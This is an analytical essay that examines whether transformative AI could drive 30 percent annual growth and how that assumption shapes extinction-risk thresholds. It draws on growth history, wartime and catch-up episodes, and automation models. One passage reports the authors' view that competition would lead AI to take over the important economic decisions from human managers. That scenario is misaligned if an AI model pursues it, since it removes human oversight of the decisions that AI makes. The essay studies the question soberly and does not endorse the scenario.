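# Could transformative AI raise economic growth to 30 percent a year, and how much extinction risk would slower growth justify?

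## What 30 percent growth means and why it is assumed

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) means AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and so could replace all human labour. Some economists model deploying TAI as a gamble that would either raise living standards much faster than ever before or cause human extinction. For each set of assumptions, their models give a tolerable extinction risk, or threshold, which is the probability of extinction at which deploying TAI and not deploying it give equal expected welfare. If the risk is below the threshold, deploying TAI gives higher expected welfare.

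In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate that the highest acceptable extinction risk is 0.28 percent. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.) This threshold applies to a single chance of extinction at the moment when the AI takes over. It assumes a curvature of utility, γ, of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent a year, and economic growth of 30 percent a year once TAI runs the economy. They report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned risks of roughly 10 to 25 percent in interviews, at least 35 times the threshold. One passage of the paper misprints the threshold as 0.0028 percent, but the table gives 0.0028 as a fraction and the discussion gives 0.28 percent.

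Growiec and Prettner call 30 percent growth an "optimistic assumption". It favours deployment, because the larger benefits of faster growth justify more risk. If growth is slower, the tolerable risk falls by an amount that depends on the model, and whether the difference matters depends on how plausible 30 percent growth is. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, analysed a similar trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) with 10 percent growth, and he called even that "extraordinarily rapid".

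### Thirty percent a year, compounded

An economy growing 30 percent a year doubles in 2.6 years. It grows about 14-fold in ten years and about 700-fold in 25. At 2 percent, which is close to the growth rate per person in rich countries for well over a century, it grows 1.6-fold in 25 years. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year would, after 25 years, consume about $66,000 a year with 2 percent growth and about $28 million with 30 percent.

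| Growth per year | Time to double | Growth over 10 years | Growth over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 1.3-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 2.6-fold | 11-fold |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 14-fold | about 700-fold |
| 35 percent (g = 0.30, compounded continuously) | 2.3 years | 20-fold | about 1,800-fold |

The last row reflects a convention in the models. Growiec and Prettner write consumption at time t as C₀e^(gt), where C₀ is consumption today and g is the growth rate with AI. This formula compounds growth continuously instead of once a year, so setting g to 0.30 gives e^0.30 = 1.35 after one year, or 35 percent growth. Annual growth of 30 percent requires a g of 0.262. After 25 years, consumption is two and a half times as high with g at 0.30 as with g at 0.262. The threshold barely changes, since Growiec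 and Prettner's equations give 0.28 percent for the higher g and 0.27 percent for the lower. Jones also compounds continuously, so his 10 percent is 10.5 percent from one year to the next.

Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, rises when people make more things and when they make better ones, so growth on this scale need not mean 700 times as many cars and loaves of bread. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) illustrates the pace with past changes. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes; with growth ten times as fast, they would have needed seven years. The first commercial mobile phone went on sale in 1983 for about $10,000 and gave half an hour of talk after ten hours of charging. By 2021, some 3.5 billion people used smartphones, a change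 that would have taken four years at the faster pace. This pace is an average over the whole economy, so some fields could stand still if others made up for them.

### Total output and what people consume

Thirty percent GWP growth refers to growth in total production. The risk models use consumption per person, because people's welfare depends on it, and the two can grow at different rates.

Population is the smaller of the differences. Davidson writes GWP as the number of people times average income, so if output grows by 30 percent and population by 1 percent, income per person grows by a little under 29 percent. Investment matters more, because nobody consumes the output that goes into new data centres and robots. In Growiec and Prettner's own framework, the growth rate with AI rises with the share of output that the economy saves. Suppose people consume 75 of every 100 units of output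 today, and a TAI-run economy reinvests so heavily that they consume only 40. Output must then grow by almost 90 percent before consumption returns to its starting level. At 30 percent a year that takes nearly two and a half years. This delay is short, but a model in which consumption rises from the first day leaves it out.

The economist Anton Korinek, who reviewed a draft of Davidson's research, begins his *Comments on GWP Growth* by asking "growth in what?" He points out that economists defined gross domestic product from an explicitly human-centred perspective. An economy in which machines mostly build more machines could record very rapid output growth while people's lives improved much more slowly. Only the improvement in people's lives counts as a benefit in the extinction gamble.

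The welfare formula in Growiec and Prettner's risk calculation assumes that consumption starts from today's level at the moment of AI takeover, immediately grows at the new rate and keeps growing at that rate forever. Someone could believe that the world economy will one day have a few years of 30 percent growth and still reject this assumption. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their framework cannot handle growth that varies over time, but they expect that adding it would leave their main conclusions intact.

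### Where the figure comes from

The number has two separate origins, and neither is a forecast.

The 30 percent figure comes partly from a definition. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), wanted to estimate when AI would have an impact as profound as the Industrial Revolution. On her rough figures, growth of world output rose from about 0.1 percent a year to about 1 percent over the course of the Industrial Revolution, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows at 2 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold acceleration means 20 to 30 percent, and she defined transformative AI as software that brings this about. Her definition, as quoted in the forum post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable.

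If TAI means AI that raises growth to 20 or 30 percent a year, the claim that TAI would raise growth that much is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. Growiec and Prettner define TAI by capability, as AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, which leaves its effect on growth an open question. The two definitions appear close together in the literature, and Growiec and Prettner also quote an older one that refers to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A reader who switches from the capability definition to the growth definition assumes that such AI would raise growth to 20 or 30 percent, which still has to be shown.

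In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Cotra's colleague Davidson examined whether ordinary economic reasoning gave grounds to dismiss her forecasts. She had put the chance of TAI, in her sense, at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. If economists had good reason to expect growth of about 3 percent until 2100, those forecasts could not be right. Davidson defined "explosive growth" as GWP growth above 30 percent a year because that is ten times the average of about 3 percent since 1900. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain".

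In his shorter account, Davidson gives AI-driven explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10 percent. In a rough derivation, he estimates a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to reach 30 percent by 2100, and a more than one in three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. Multiplying the two lower bounds gives 10 percent. He also gives a probability of at least 25 percent to growth slowing so much by 2100 that the world economy doubles only about every 50 years, which is about 1.4 percent growth a year.

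The one-in-three figure is the relevant one for the extinction gamble because the risk models begin when TAI takes over. Progress in AI since 2021 affects estimates of when human-level systems will arrive much more than estimates of what the economy will do afterwards. Growiec and Prettner cite Davidson when they describe 30 percent growth as what "techno-optimists" predict, but Davidson gave slower growth a probability of up to two-thirds, even with AI that could replace human workers in most jobs, including scientific research and running factories.

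The other source of the 30 percent figure is an extrapolation from the past growth of computing. Growiec and Prettner argue that once machines can do all the work, people no longer limit production, and output can grow about as fast as the stock of computers and robots. They base that rate on Moore's Law, the tendency of computing hardware to improve exponentially, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year historically. Whether the rest of the economy would grow as fast as its computers is a question for growth theory. The figure itself is a past rate for one kind of equipment, applied to the output of the whole world after a change that has not yet happened.

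They assume that energy and the hardware that computers depend on will be plentiful enough not to hold growth back, but acknowledge that power supply, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could. They also allow that developments such as fusion power or quantum computing could make growth faster than expected. Their figure would be higher if they had based it on the computing power used to train the largest AI models, which has recently grown much faster than Moore's Law. Their tables cover growth rates from 5 to 40 percent, but the headline thresholds use 30 percent, the top of their historical range.

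In Growiec and Prettner's account, growth explodes only if TAI takes over the important decisions, because slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. They expect growth under human control to be faster than without TAI but not explosive, and they count no extinction risk from AI in that case. They therefore assume that 30 percent growth and extinction risk occur together. Slower AI-driven growth might also be safer, and a calculation that lowers the growth rate but keeps the takeover misses that possibility.

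The two different routes end near the same number, which is suggestive, but I would not read much into it, because Cotra's range is defined as ten times recent growth and Moore's Law happens to run at about that multiple. Other economists describing very large effects have chosen lower numbers. Jones says that with 10 percent he is "giving the benefit of the doubt" to AI, since in a standard model of research-driven growth that rate would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does. In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year in the extreme scenario, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

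### The tools of the risk models

Calculating how much extinction risk a given growth rate would justify requires assumptions about how much better off people are when they consume more, how much the future counts, and what is lost if everyone dies.

Economists value consumption with a utility function, which assigns a level of well-being to each level of consumption. Both papers use the same family of functions, in which the curvature, γ, measures how fast an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. (Growiec and Prettner write θ for it.) When γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. When γ is 1.5, it is worth about 35 percent as much, and when γ is 2, a quarter as much.

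If γ is exactly 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being and utility can rise without limit. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the additions sum to a finite total, so utility has a ceiling. With γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's function becomes u = 2 − 2/√C, where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and the ceiling is 2. Utility is 1 at 4 times subsistence, 1.8 at 100 times, and 1.98 at 10,000 times. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most empirical estimates of individual risk aversion are in that range.

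The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the weight on future well-being falls in a model. At 3 percent, well-being 25 years from now counts for 47 percent as much as the same well-being today, and well-being 100 years from now counts for 5 percent as much. At 1 percent, the weights are 78 and 37 percent. Discounting also puts a finite value on an endless future. A constant level of well-being that lasts forever is worth as much as 33 undiscounted years of it when ρ is 3 percent, and 100 years when ρ is 1 percent. The discount rate matters for the growth question because fast and slow growth may lead to the same ceiling and differ mainly in how soon people get near it.

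The loss from extinction depends on how much better life is than death, and both papers set the value of being dead at zero. Jones measures the value of life with v, the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption per person. The formula is v = u(c)/(u′(c)·c), where u(c) is the well-being from a year of life, u′(c) is the well-being added by the last dollar of consumption, and c is the year's consumption. For the United States, he values the life of a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years at around $10 million. That comes to about $250,000 a year, compared with consumption of about $40,000, so v is about 6. A person with that valuation would give up about $2,500, or 6 percent of a year's consumption, to remove a 1 percent chance of losing the year. When γ is 1 or more, v rises with consumption, so it makes less sense for people to risk their lives to become richer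 as their wealth grows.

W₀ is total discounted welfare without TAI, and W is total discounted welfare with TAI if all goes well. Extinction brings zero welfare, so a one-off extinction risk δ leaves expected welfare of (1 − δ)W. The threshold, δ* = 1 − W₀/W, is the risk at which this equals W₀. If the danger persists for as long as people use the AI, an annual risk, h, replaces δ. An annual risk of 1 percent adds up to about a one-in-three chance of extinction over 40 years.

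A simplified example shows how growth affects the threshold. It uses Jones's function with γ = 2, scaled so that v is 6 today, which puts current well-being at 6 and its ceiling at 7. Suppose consumption would stay constant forever without TAI, and TAI would double it overnight. Well-being would rise to 6.5, and the threshold would be 1 − 6/6.5, or 7.7 percent. If TAI instead made consumption infinite overnight, well-being would reach 7 and the threshold would be 14.3 percent, so the first doubling justifies more than half the risk that infinite consumption would. With logarithmic utility and the same starting point, a doubling justifies a risk of 10 percent, a 700-fold increase justifies 52 percent, and the threshold approaches 100 percent as consumption grows further.

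Growiec and Prettner put growth without TAI at 1.75 percent a year. By the same formula, the 0.28 percent threshold in their baseline means that raising growth to 30 percent, immediately and for ever, increases total welfare by only 0.28 percent. This rather odd result is possible only if people today already live very close to the ceiling.

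## The historical record of growth

The world economy's annual growth rate has risen about tenfold twice. According to Davidson's summary, it took thousands of years to go from 0.03 percent to 0.3 percent, then only a few hundred to reach 3 percent. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that causes a third such rise. But growth in the richest countries has been steady for well over a century. Whether the record makes 30 percent look plausible depends heavily on which of these two patterns one extrapolates.

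Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled a series for gross world product from prehistory to 2019. In 1990 dollars, his estimates of annual output rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Output doubled about nine times in the first 11,800 years and between six and seven times in the last 200. The growth rates in the table are derived from his figures.

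| Period | Growth of world output per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BCE | 0.005 percent | 15,000 years |
| 5000 BCE to 1 CE | 0.07 percent | 950 years |
| 1 to 1000 | 0.04 percent | 1,600 years |
| 1000 to 1500 | 0.17 percent | 420 years |
| 1500 to 1700 | 0.19 percent | 370 years |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.5 percent | 130 years |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.8 percent | 82 years |
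| 1870 to 1913 | 2.1 percent | 33 years |
| 1913 to 1950 | 1.8 percent | 39 years |
| 1950 to 1973 | 4.9 percent | 14 years |
| 1973 to 2000 | 3.1 percent | 22 years |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7 percent | 19 years |

Until about 1700, economic growth came mostly from rising population rather than rising incomes. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, the population in this series rose 150-fold, while average income rose from $400 to $658 a year. From 1820 to 2008, average income rose about 11-fold and population about sixfold. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes the same pattern in living standards, which barely changed for thousands of years and then rose dramatically in less than two centuries.

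World output has grown by an average of about 3 percent a year since 1900, but that includes population growth and the catching up of poorer countries. Economists therefore often look instead at output per person in the United States, which has been at or near the technological frontier throughout. Output per person there has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. The fastest year of world growth since 1950 was 1964, when output rose by 7.3 percent in Roodman's series.

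### How far to trust the early figures

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so historians estimate it by multiplying population by a guess at average income. They estimate population from ancient censuses and from how many people a given kind of farming could feed. The most widely used population figures come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

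Roodman takes error ranges for the population figures from a historical land-use database: 5 percent either way for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because later authors copied and adjusted earlier estimates. The income figures are even less certain. The $400 for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of bare subsistence. For most dates before 1500, the series assumes that income rose and fell with population. It therefore shows average income dropping slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

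Other reasonable estimates give a different history of growth. DeLong (1998) estimated early incomes from population growth and had average income rising by about a fifth in the first millennium, while the later estimates that Roodman prefers have it falling slightly. Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy puts the doubling time ten thousand years ago at around 3,000 years, while the table above implies 15,000. Davidson also allows that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. Growth was certainly far slower in the past than it is now, but it is unclear whether it sped up gradually during those 6,500 years.

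### A curve that reaches infinity

Someone who takes the whole series as the guide can fit a curve in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If y is output, the equation is

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), or equivalently: growth rate = s·y^B

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential, at the same percentage rate forever. If B is 1, an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate.

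With any B above 0, output reaches infinity at a finite date. If B = 1 and the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, because the economy is then twice as large and grows twice as fast. The one after that takes 250, and so on. The infinitely many doublings take 2,000 years in total. With a smaller positive B, the doubling times shrink more slowly, but their sum is still finite. The time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(B × the current growth rate).

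Researchers first applied this equation to population. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to 2,000 years of data and predicted, apparently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has halved since. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) explained the pattern economically and tested his explanation on population estimates going back a million years. He found that for most of history the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to its level, which corresponds to a B of about 1.

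Roodman modeled output instead of population and added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole later path. His preferred estimate, from data since 10,000 BCE, is a B of 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46 percent, and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. In the fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped the shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), his less technical account, gives a median date for infinite output of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data move the median to 2041 or 2060. Shifting all the historical figures up or down in proportion to their uncertainty moves the median by only three or four years.

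The curve has fit recent data poorly. With a B of 0.55 and output reaching infinity in 2047, it implies that the world economy was growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. The curve rises by more than 50 percent between 2019 and 2025, while actual output, after the pandemic slump and the rebound, rose by about a fifth.

Roodman notes in his technical paper that growth since 1960 has increasingly fallen short of the model's predictions. When he fitted the model to data ending in 2000, the median predicted date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data made it 16 years later. With DeLong's income figures and the same 2000 cut-off, the median was 2022, which has passed. If the world economy keeps growing at about 3 percent a year, refitting the model to newer data will tend to give a later date.

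Roodman treats the projected infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory assumes and could grow enormously or collapse, not as a forecast. When he adds natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy grows explosively and then shrinks to almost nothing. Taken literally, the curve also gives little support to the extinction-risk models' assumption that growth jumps to 30 percent and stays there. The growth rate on the curve passes 30 percent around 2040 and keeps rising until the equation breaks down about seven years later.

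### Why growth stopped accelerating

The evidence for steady modern growth is more recent and much better measured than the evidence for the earlier acceleration. Davidson would give the steady trend more weight for the near future and the accelerating trend more weight over longer periods. A better way to choose between them is to ask why the acceleration ended. If whatever caused the acceleration could return, a century of steady growth is a poor guide to growth after that.

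Kremer's explanation of the acceleration starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, whereas only one farmer can use a plough at a time. Before industrialisation, a better farming method mostly let the land feed more people at about the same standard of living. The larger population then produced more ideas, which allowed the population to grow further.

He also found a test that does not rely on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut five human populations off from one another: those of Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If people are the source of ideas, the larger populations should have advanced faster. By 1500 the five regions ranked in exactly the same order by technology as by initial population, which had a 1 in 120 chance of happening at random. But these are only five cases, and the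 larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

From about 1880, people in richer countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. It later spread to most of the world. Women worldwide had an average of 5.0 children in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s. New ideas still raised output, but the gains went into higher incomes instead of larger populations, so the number of people available to have ideas no longer rose in step with output. On this account, growth should have stopped accelerating soon after the transition, and in the leading economies it did. World growth kept rising until the 1960s, which Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy attributes to poorer countries catching up.

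If AI systems could do research and every other kind of work, extra output could buy more of them, and the old feedback might start again with machines in place of people. The steady growth since 1900 would then be evidence only about economies that cannot turn output into more workers. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) say that the theory explains both the acceleration of growth and its end, and they take this as a reason to trust what it implies about AI, though they allow for institutional explanations.

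Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet growth in output per person hardly changed. This is hard to explain if the supply of people governs growth. Part of the explanation is that a rising share of workers went into research, so the number of researchers kept growing quickly. That can keep growth steady for a long time, but the share cannot rise forever. Roodman concludes that economists can explain the long acceleration more easily than the steadiness that followed it, and that the steady period might be a pause of a century or two. By the same reasoning, growth could also slow permanently as population growth falls further.

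### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The feedback story depends on growth having sped up gradually over thousands of years. The same data may instead reflect a few separate jumps in the growth rate, with roughly constant growth between them. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits this pattern to a version of DeLong's series that goes back two million years. In his preferred fit, the economy doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years once they farmed, and it is now moving towards an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years. This fit had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best accelerating curve of the kind described above, which reached infinity in 2004.

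Hanson then estimated that another jump like the earlier ones would cut the economy's doubling time to between one and two and a half weeks. An economy that doubles every two weeks grows about 67 million-fold in a year. But he was extrapolating from three earlier speed-ups, one of them the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. His fit also has an industrial mode, with a doubling time of 6.3 years or almost 12 percent growth a year, overtaking the older mode in 2020, which has not happened on schedule. He expected the change to be very gradual, so the delay is not decisive evidence against his fit, but the world economy's latest doubling took 19 years, and the doubling time shows no sign of approaching 6.3 years.

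Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argued against the smooth curve and started a long dispute. In a comment on it, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested, and rejected, a B of exactly 1, whereas any value above 0 still gives accelerating growth. Roodman is right about the mathematics, but his objection does not settle whether the rise was gradual, because a curve with a B of 0.55 can pass close to a series that consists of two or three steps.

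Roodman's own checks point to a break around industrialisation. He fitted his model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. He reports that actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations, and that when he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, actual output was again above the 90th percentile. Three results that high in a row are unlikely if the industrial revolution was an ordinary fluctuation on a smooth curve.

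Most economic papers treat the acceleration in growth as a one-off change. In a well-known model by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, fixed land limits growth under farming until technology is good enough for firms to profit from methods that need little land. Growth then rises once and stays at its new level. Such a model gives less reason to expect that AI would speed growth up again, because growth in it doesn't depend on turning output into more minds. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson concedes that the pre-modern data are too uncertain to show how much each mechanism contributed, although he thinks the feedback was important. Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation, calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes.

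So the long series is weak evidence for 30 percent growth in particular. But it casts doubt on the claim that 3 percent is a natural maximum, since the same claim about 0.3 percent would have been wrong in 1700.

### The fastest episodes on record

Individual countries and cities have grown much faster than the world as a whole. Their experience helps show how quickly people have ever managed to build factories, houses, power stations and everything else an economy needs. The rates below come from official national and city statistics, and are rounded because statistical offices revise them.

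| Episode | Growth of real output per year | Duration | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1956 to 1973 | about 9 percent | 17 years | catch-up |
| South Korea, early 1960s to mid-1990s | about 9 percent | three decades | catch-up |
| China, 1979 to 2018 | about 9.5 percent | four decades | catch-up |
| Shenzhen, 1980 to 2019 | about 21 percent | four decades | migration and outside investment |
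| United States, 1940 to 1944 | about 15 percent | four years | war mobilisation |
| Guyana, 2019 to 2024 | about 40 percent | five years | offshore oil |

Recoveries after a collapse do not belong in this list. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that France's output grew by about half in 1946, but it did so because the war and occupation had pushed it so far down. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude such cases by counting growth as explosive only if output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent.

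Japan, South Korea and China grew fast by catching up. They saved and invested a large share of their output, moved workers from farms to factories, and adopted machines and methods that richer countries had developed. Much of the growth was physical construction, and Japan's steel production rose by about 15 percent a year between 1955 and 1973. Even with designs available from abroad, none of the three sustained much more than 9 or 10 percent growth for the economy as a whole. China's best official year since 1979 was 1984, at about 15 percent, and some economists think the official figures overstate its growth. Japan's growth fell to about 4 percent after 1973 and to around 1 percent from the 1990s, once there was less left to copy. These countries show that people can build an entire industrial economy at 9 percent a year for decades, but they are not evidence that an economy can grow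 three times as fast.

**Shenzhen** is the closest historical example of 30 percent annual growth through physical construction. When China made it a special economic zone in 1980, about 330,000 people lived there, and by 2019 it had well over 13 million. In the first half of the 1980s official growth averaged around 50 percent a year, from a very small base. Over the four decades, population and output per person each grew by about 10 percent a year, so roughly half the growth came from adding people. Workers arrived from the rest of China, money and orders came through Hong Kong, and other places made much of the cement, steel and machinery. A city can grow at 30 percent or more when a much larger economy supplies its inputs, but the world as a whole has no larger economy to draw on.

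The United States between 1940 and 1944 is the best test of how fast a country at the technological frontier can grow, because it depended mostly on its own factories and workers. Real output rose by about 18 percent in 1941, 19 percent in 1942 and 17 percent in 1943, and was more than 75 percent higher in 1944 than in 1940. Some industries grew far faster. Manufacturers delivered about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, equivalent to doubling every year.

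This growth depended on conditions that could not last. Unemployment fell from almost 15 percent of the labour force in 1940 to just over 1 percent in 1944, and carmakers switched from civilian cars to tanks and aircraft. Total consumption rose by only about a tenth over the four years, so growth of this kind would justify little extinction risk. Measured output fell by more than 11 percent in 1946, after the war ended and the government stopped buying weapons. Economists also disagree about how to value munitions that no one bought in an ordinary market. Even so, the episode shows that a frontier economy can increase its physical output at about half the 30 percent rate for a few years when it has idle workers and the government decides what to build.

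Guyana's national growth rate has averaged more than 30 percent a year. An ExxonMobil-led group began pumping oil off its coast in December 2019, and five years later real output was more than five times as high, which amounts to growth of about 40 percent a year. Guyana has about 800,000 people, and the growth came largely from extracting oil with vessels built abroad. The rest of the economy grew more slowly, though still by more than 10 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. Output also overstates what Guyanese people gained, because the contract lets the companies first recover their costs from most of the revenue.

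Rich countries can record very high growth without a matching increase in what they produce. Ireland's official output rose by about 25 percent in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved patents and other assets there for tax reasons. A future official figure of 30 percent would need to be checked for similar distortions.

Apart from recoveries and accounting changes like Ireland's, no frontier economy has grown by 30 percent in even a single year. Among the large ones, the United States came closest, with 19 percent in 1942. The risk models assume growth faster than that forever, and it is fair to count this against them. But workers were scarce in almost all the economies in the historical record, and growth was often fastest where the shortage eased, through migration in Shenzhen and the hiring of the unemployed in wartime America. No economy has yet been able to manufacture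 its workers, so the record doesn't show how fast one would grow if it could.

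## Growth theory: when automation could produce 30 percent and when it could not

No existing economy can manufacture its own workers, so economists use models to estimate how fast one would grow. In the standard models, growth could reach 30 percent a year if machines could do every task and were cheap enough to build. If even a small part of production still required people, growth could surge for a while but would then become slow again. Economists who disagree about whether AI could produce 30 percent growth mostly disagree about which of these cases it would lead to.

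### Growth from building more machines

Investment alone cannot keep today's economies growing, because adding machines does not add workers. A second laptop adds little to what one clerk can do. In a common approximation, output rises with the cube root of capital (machines, buildings and equipment), so doubling capital with the same number of workers raises output by only about 26 percent.

If machines can also do the workers' jobs, an economy can double everything that production requires. Output then rises in proportion to capital, and the growth rate is

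growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

Suppose capital worth 100 produces 40 a year, people invest half of that, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. Investment adds 20 and wear removes 5, so capital and output both grow by 15 percent a year. The ratio of output to capital in this example, 0.4, is roughly today's. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) start their simulations of the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* with capital worth 2.5 years of output, which is the same ratio.

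With the same 50 percent saving rate and 5 percent depreciation, 30 percent growth requires each unit of capital to produce 0.7 units of output a year, since 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.30. That is 75 percent more than today. If people save only 20 percent, the investment rate Jones and Tonetti assume, each unit must produce 1.75.

Whether automation would raise output per unit of capital that far depends on how much it costs to build a machine that replaces a worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing hardware would cost about $15,000 per worker, assuming that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which on their preferred estimate performs 10^15 calculations a second. The table applies their formula to several costs, with depreciation of 5 percent.

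| Cost of a machine worker | Output per unit of capital | Growth with 20 percent saving | Growth with 50 percent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 25 percent | 70 percent |
| $45,000 | 0.7 | 9 percent | 30 percent |
| $115,000 | 0.36 | 2 percent | 13 percent |
| $150,000 | 0.3 | 1 percent | 10 percent |

The $150,000 row assumes the brain does ten times as much computation as in the preferred estimate, and Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at the hardware prices of the time. Their $15,000 figure also leaves out robots. They put the price of an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding at around $100,000, and the $115,000 row adds one for every machine worker. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so the cost of computing may soon matter little. The price of robots could then determine whether accumulation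 alone gives 30 percent growth or closer to 13.

Depreciation is another weak point. A rate of 5 percent a year suits an economy whose capital is largely buildings, but Erdil and Besiroglu assume in their own cost estimate that a chip runs for three years. If 30 percent of capital wears out each year, an economy that saves half its output needs 1.2 units of output per unit of capital to grow by 30 percent, three times today's ratio.

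This calculation assumes that machines invent nothing. In a review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. They describe this result as robust, which is true of its direction, but the size of the increase depends on costs that nobody will know until such machines exist.

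### Hardware, software and human decisions

Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result with a different model. In a framework from Growiec's earlier work, production needs physical action ("hardware") and instructions ("software"). Muscles, engines and robots supply the action, while human thought and computer code supply the instructions. Human thought has been the scarce part because each person has one brain that nobody can copy, whereas code can run on every machine. If AI could supply all the instructions, hardware would become the scarce part and determine how fast the economy grows.

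Growiec and Prettner take that pace from Moore's Law, not from saving and costs, so the accumulation formula is a useful check on it. If output per unit of capital stays at today's level, even an economy that saves half its output grows at only half that rate.

In this kind of model, growth can continue for ever even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. When the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, output per machine falls towards a floor as the economy adds machines, and growth can continue if the saving rate times that floor exceeds the depreciation rate. When the elasticity is 1 or less, there is no floor, and accumulation without technical progress eventually stops raising output. Growiec and Prettner therefore place the threshold for self-sustaining growth at an elasticity somewhere above 1, depending on the other parameters.

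In Growiec and Prettner's account, explosive growth also requires AI to take over the important decisions, and they think competition would bring this about. A firm whose managers approve every step would lose business to one whose AI decides orders of magnitude faster. They expect the same pressure on whole economies and doubt that people could resist it for long. How much human decisions would slow growth depends on how much of production has to wait for them.

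### When automated research speeds up growth

Accumulation gives fast growth with unchanging technology. If AI also does research, technology improves faster, and the gains can pay for still more research. Economists describe the production of ideas with an equation of this form:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

Here A is the level of technology, R is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. People find the easy ideas first, so the exponent φ is above 0 and the same research effort produces slower growth as A rises.

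The ratio λ/φ measures the returns to research. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. With that value, research effort must rise almost ninefold every time technology doubles to keep technology growing at the same rate. The number of human researchers cannot keep rising like that for long, but an economy could use its output to buy more AI researchers.

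Suppose output doubles, and the economy doubles both its capital and its research spending. If b is the exponent on capital in production, the extra capital multiplies output by 2^b. The extra research eventually multiplies it by 2^(λ/φ). When

λ/φ + b > 1,

output more than doubles again, so each round of reinvestment adds more than the one before and growth accelerates. If machines can do all production, doubling them doubles output. Then b is 1, and any useful research at all is enough. With λ/φ at 0.32, b must exceed 0.68.

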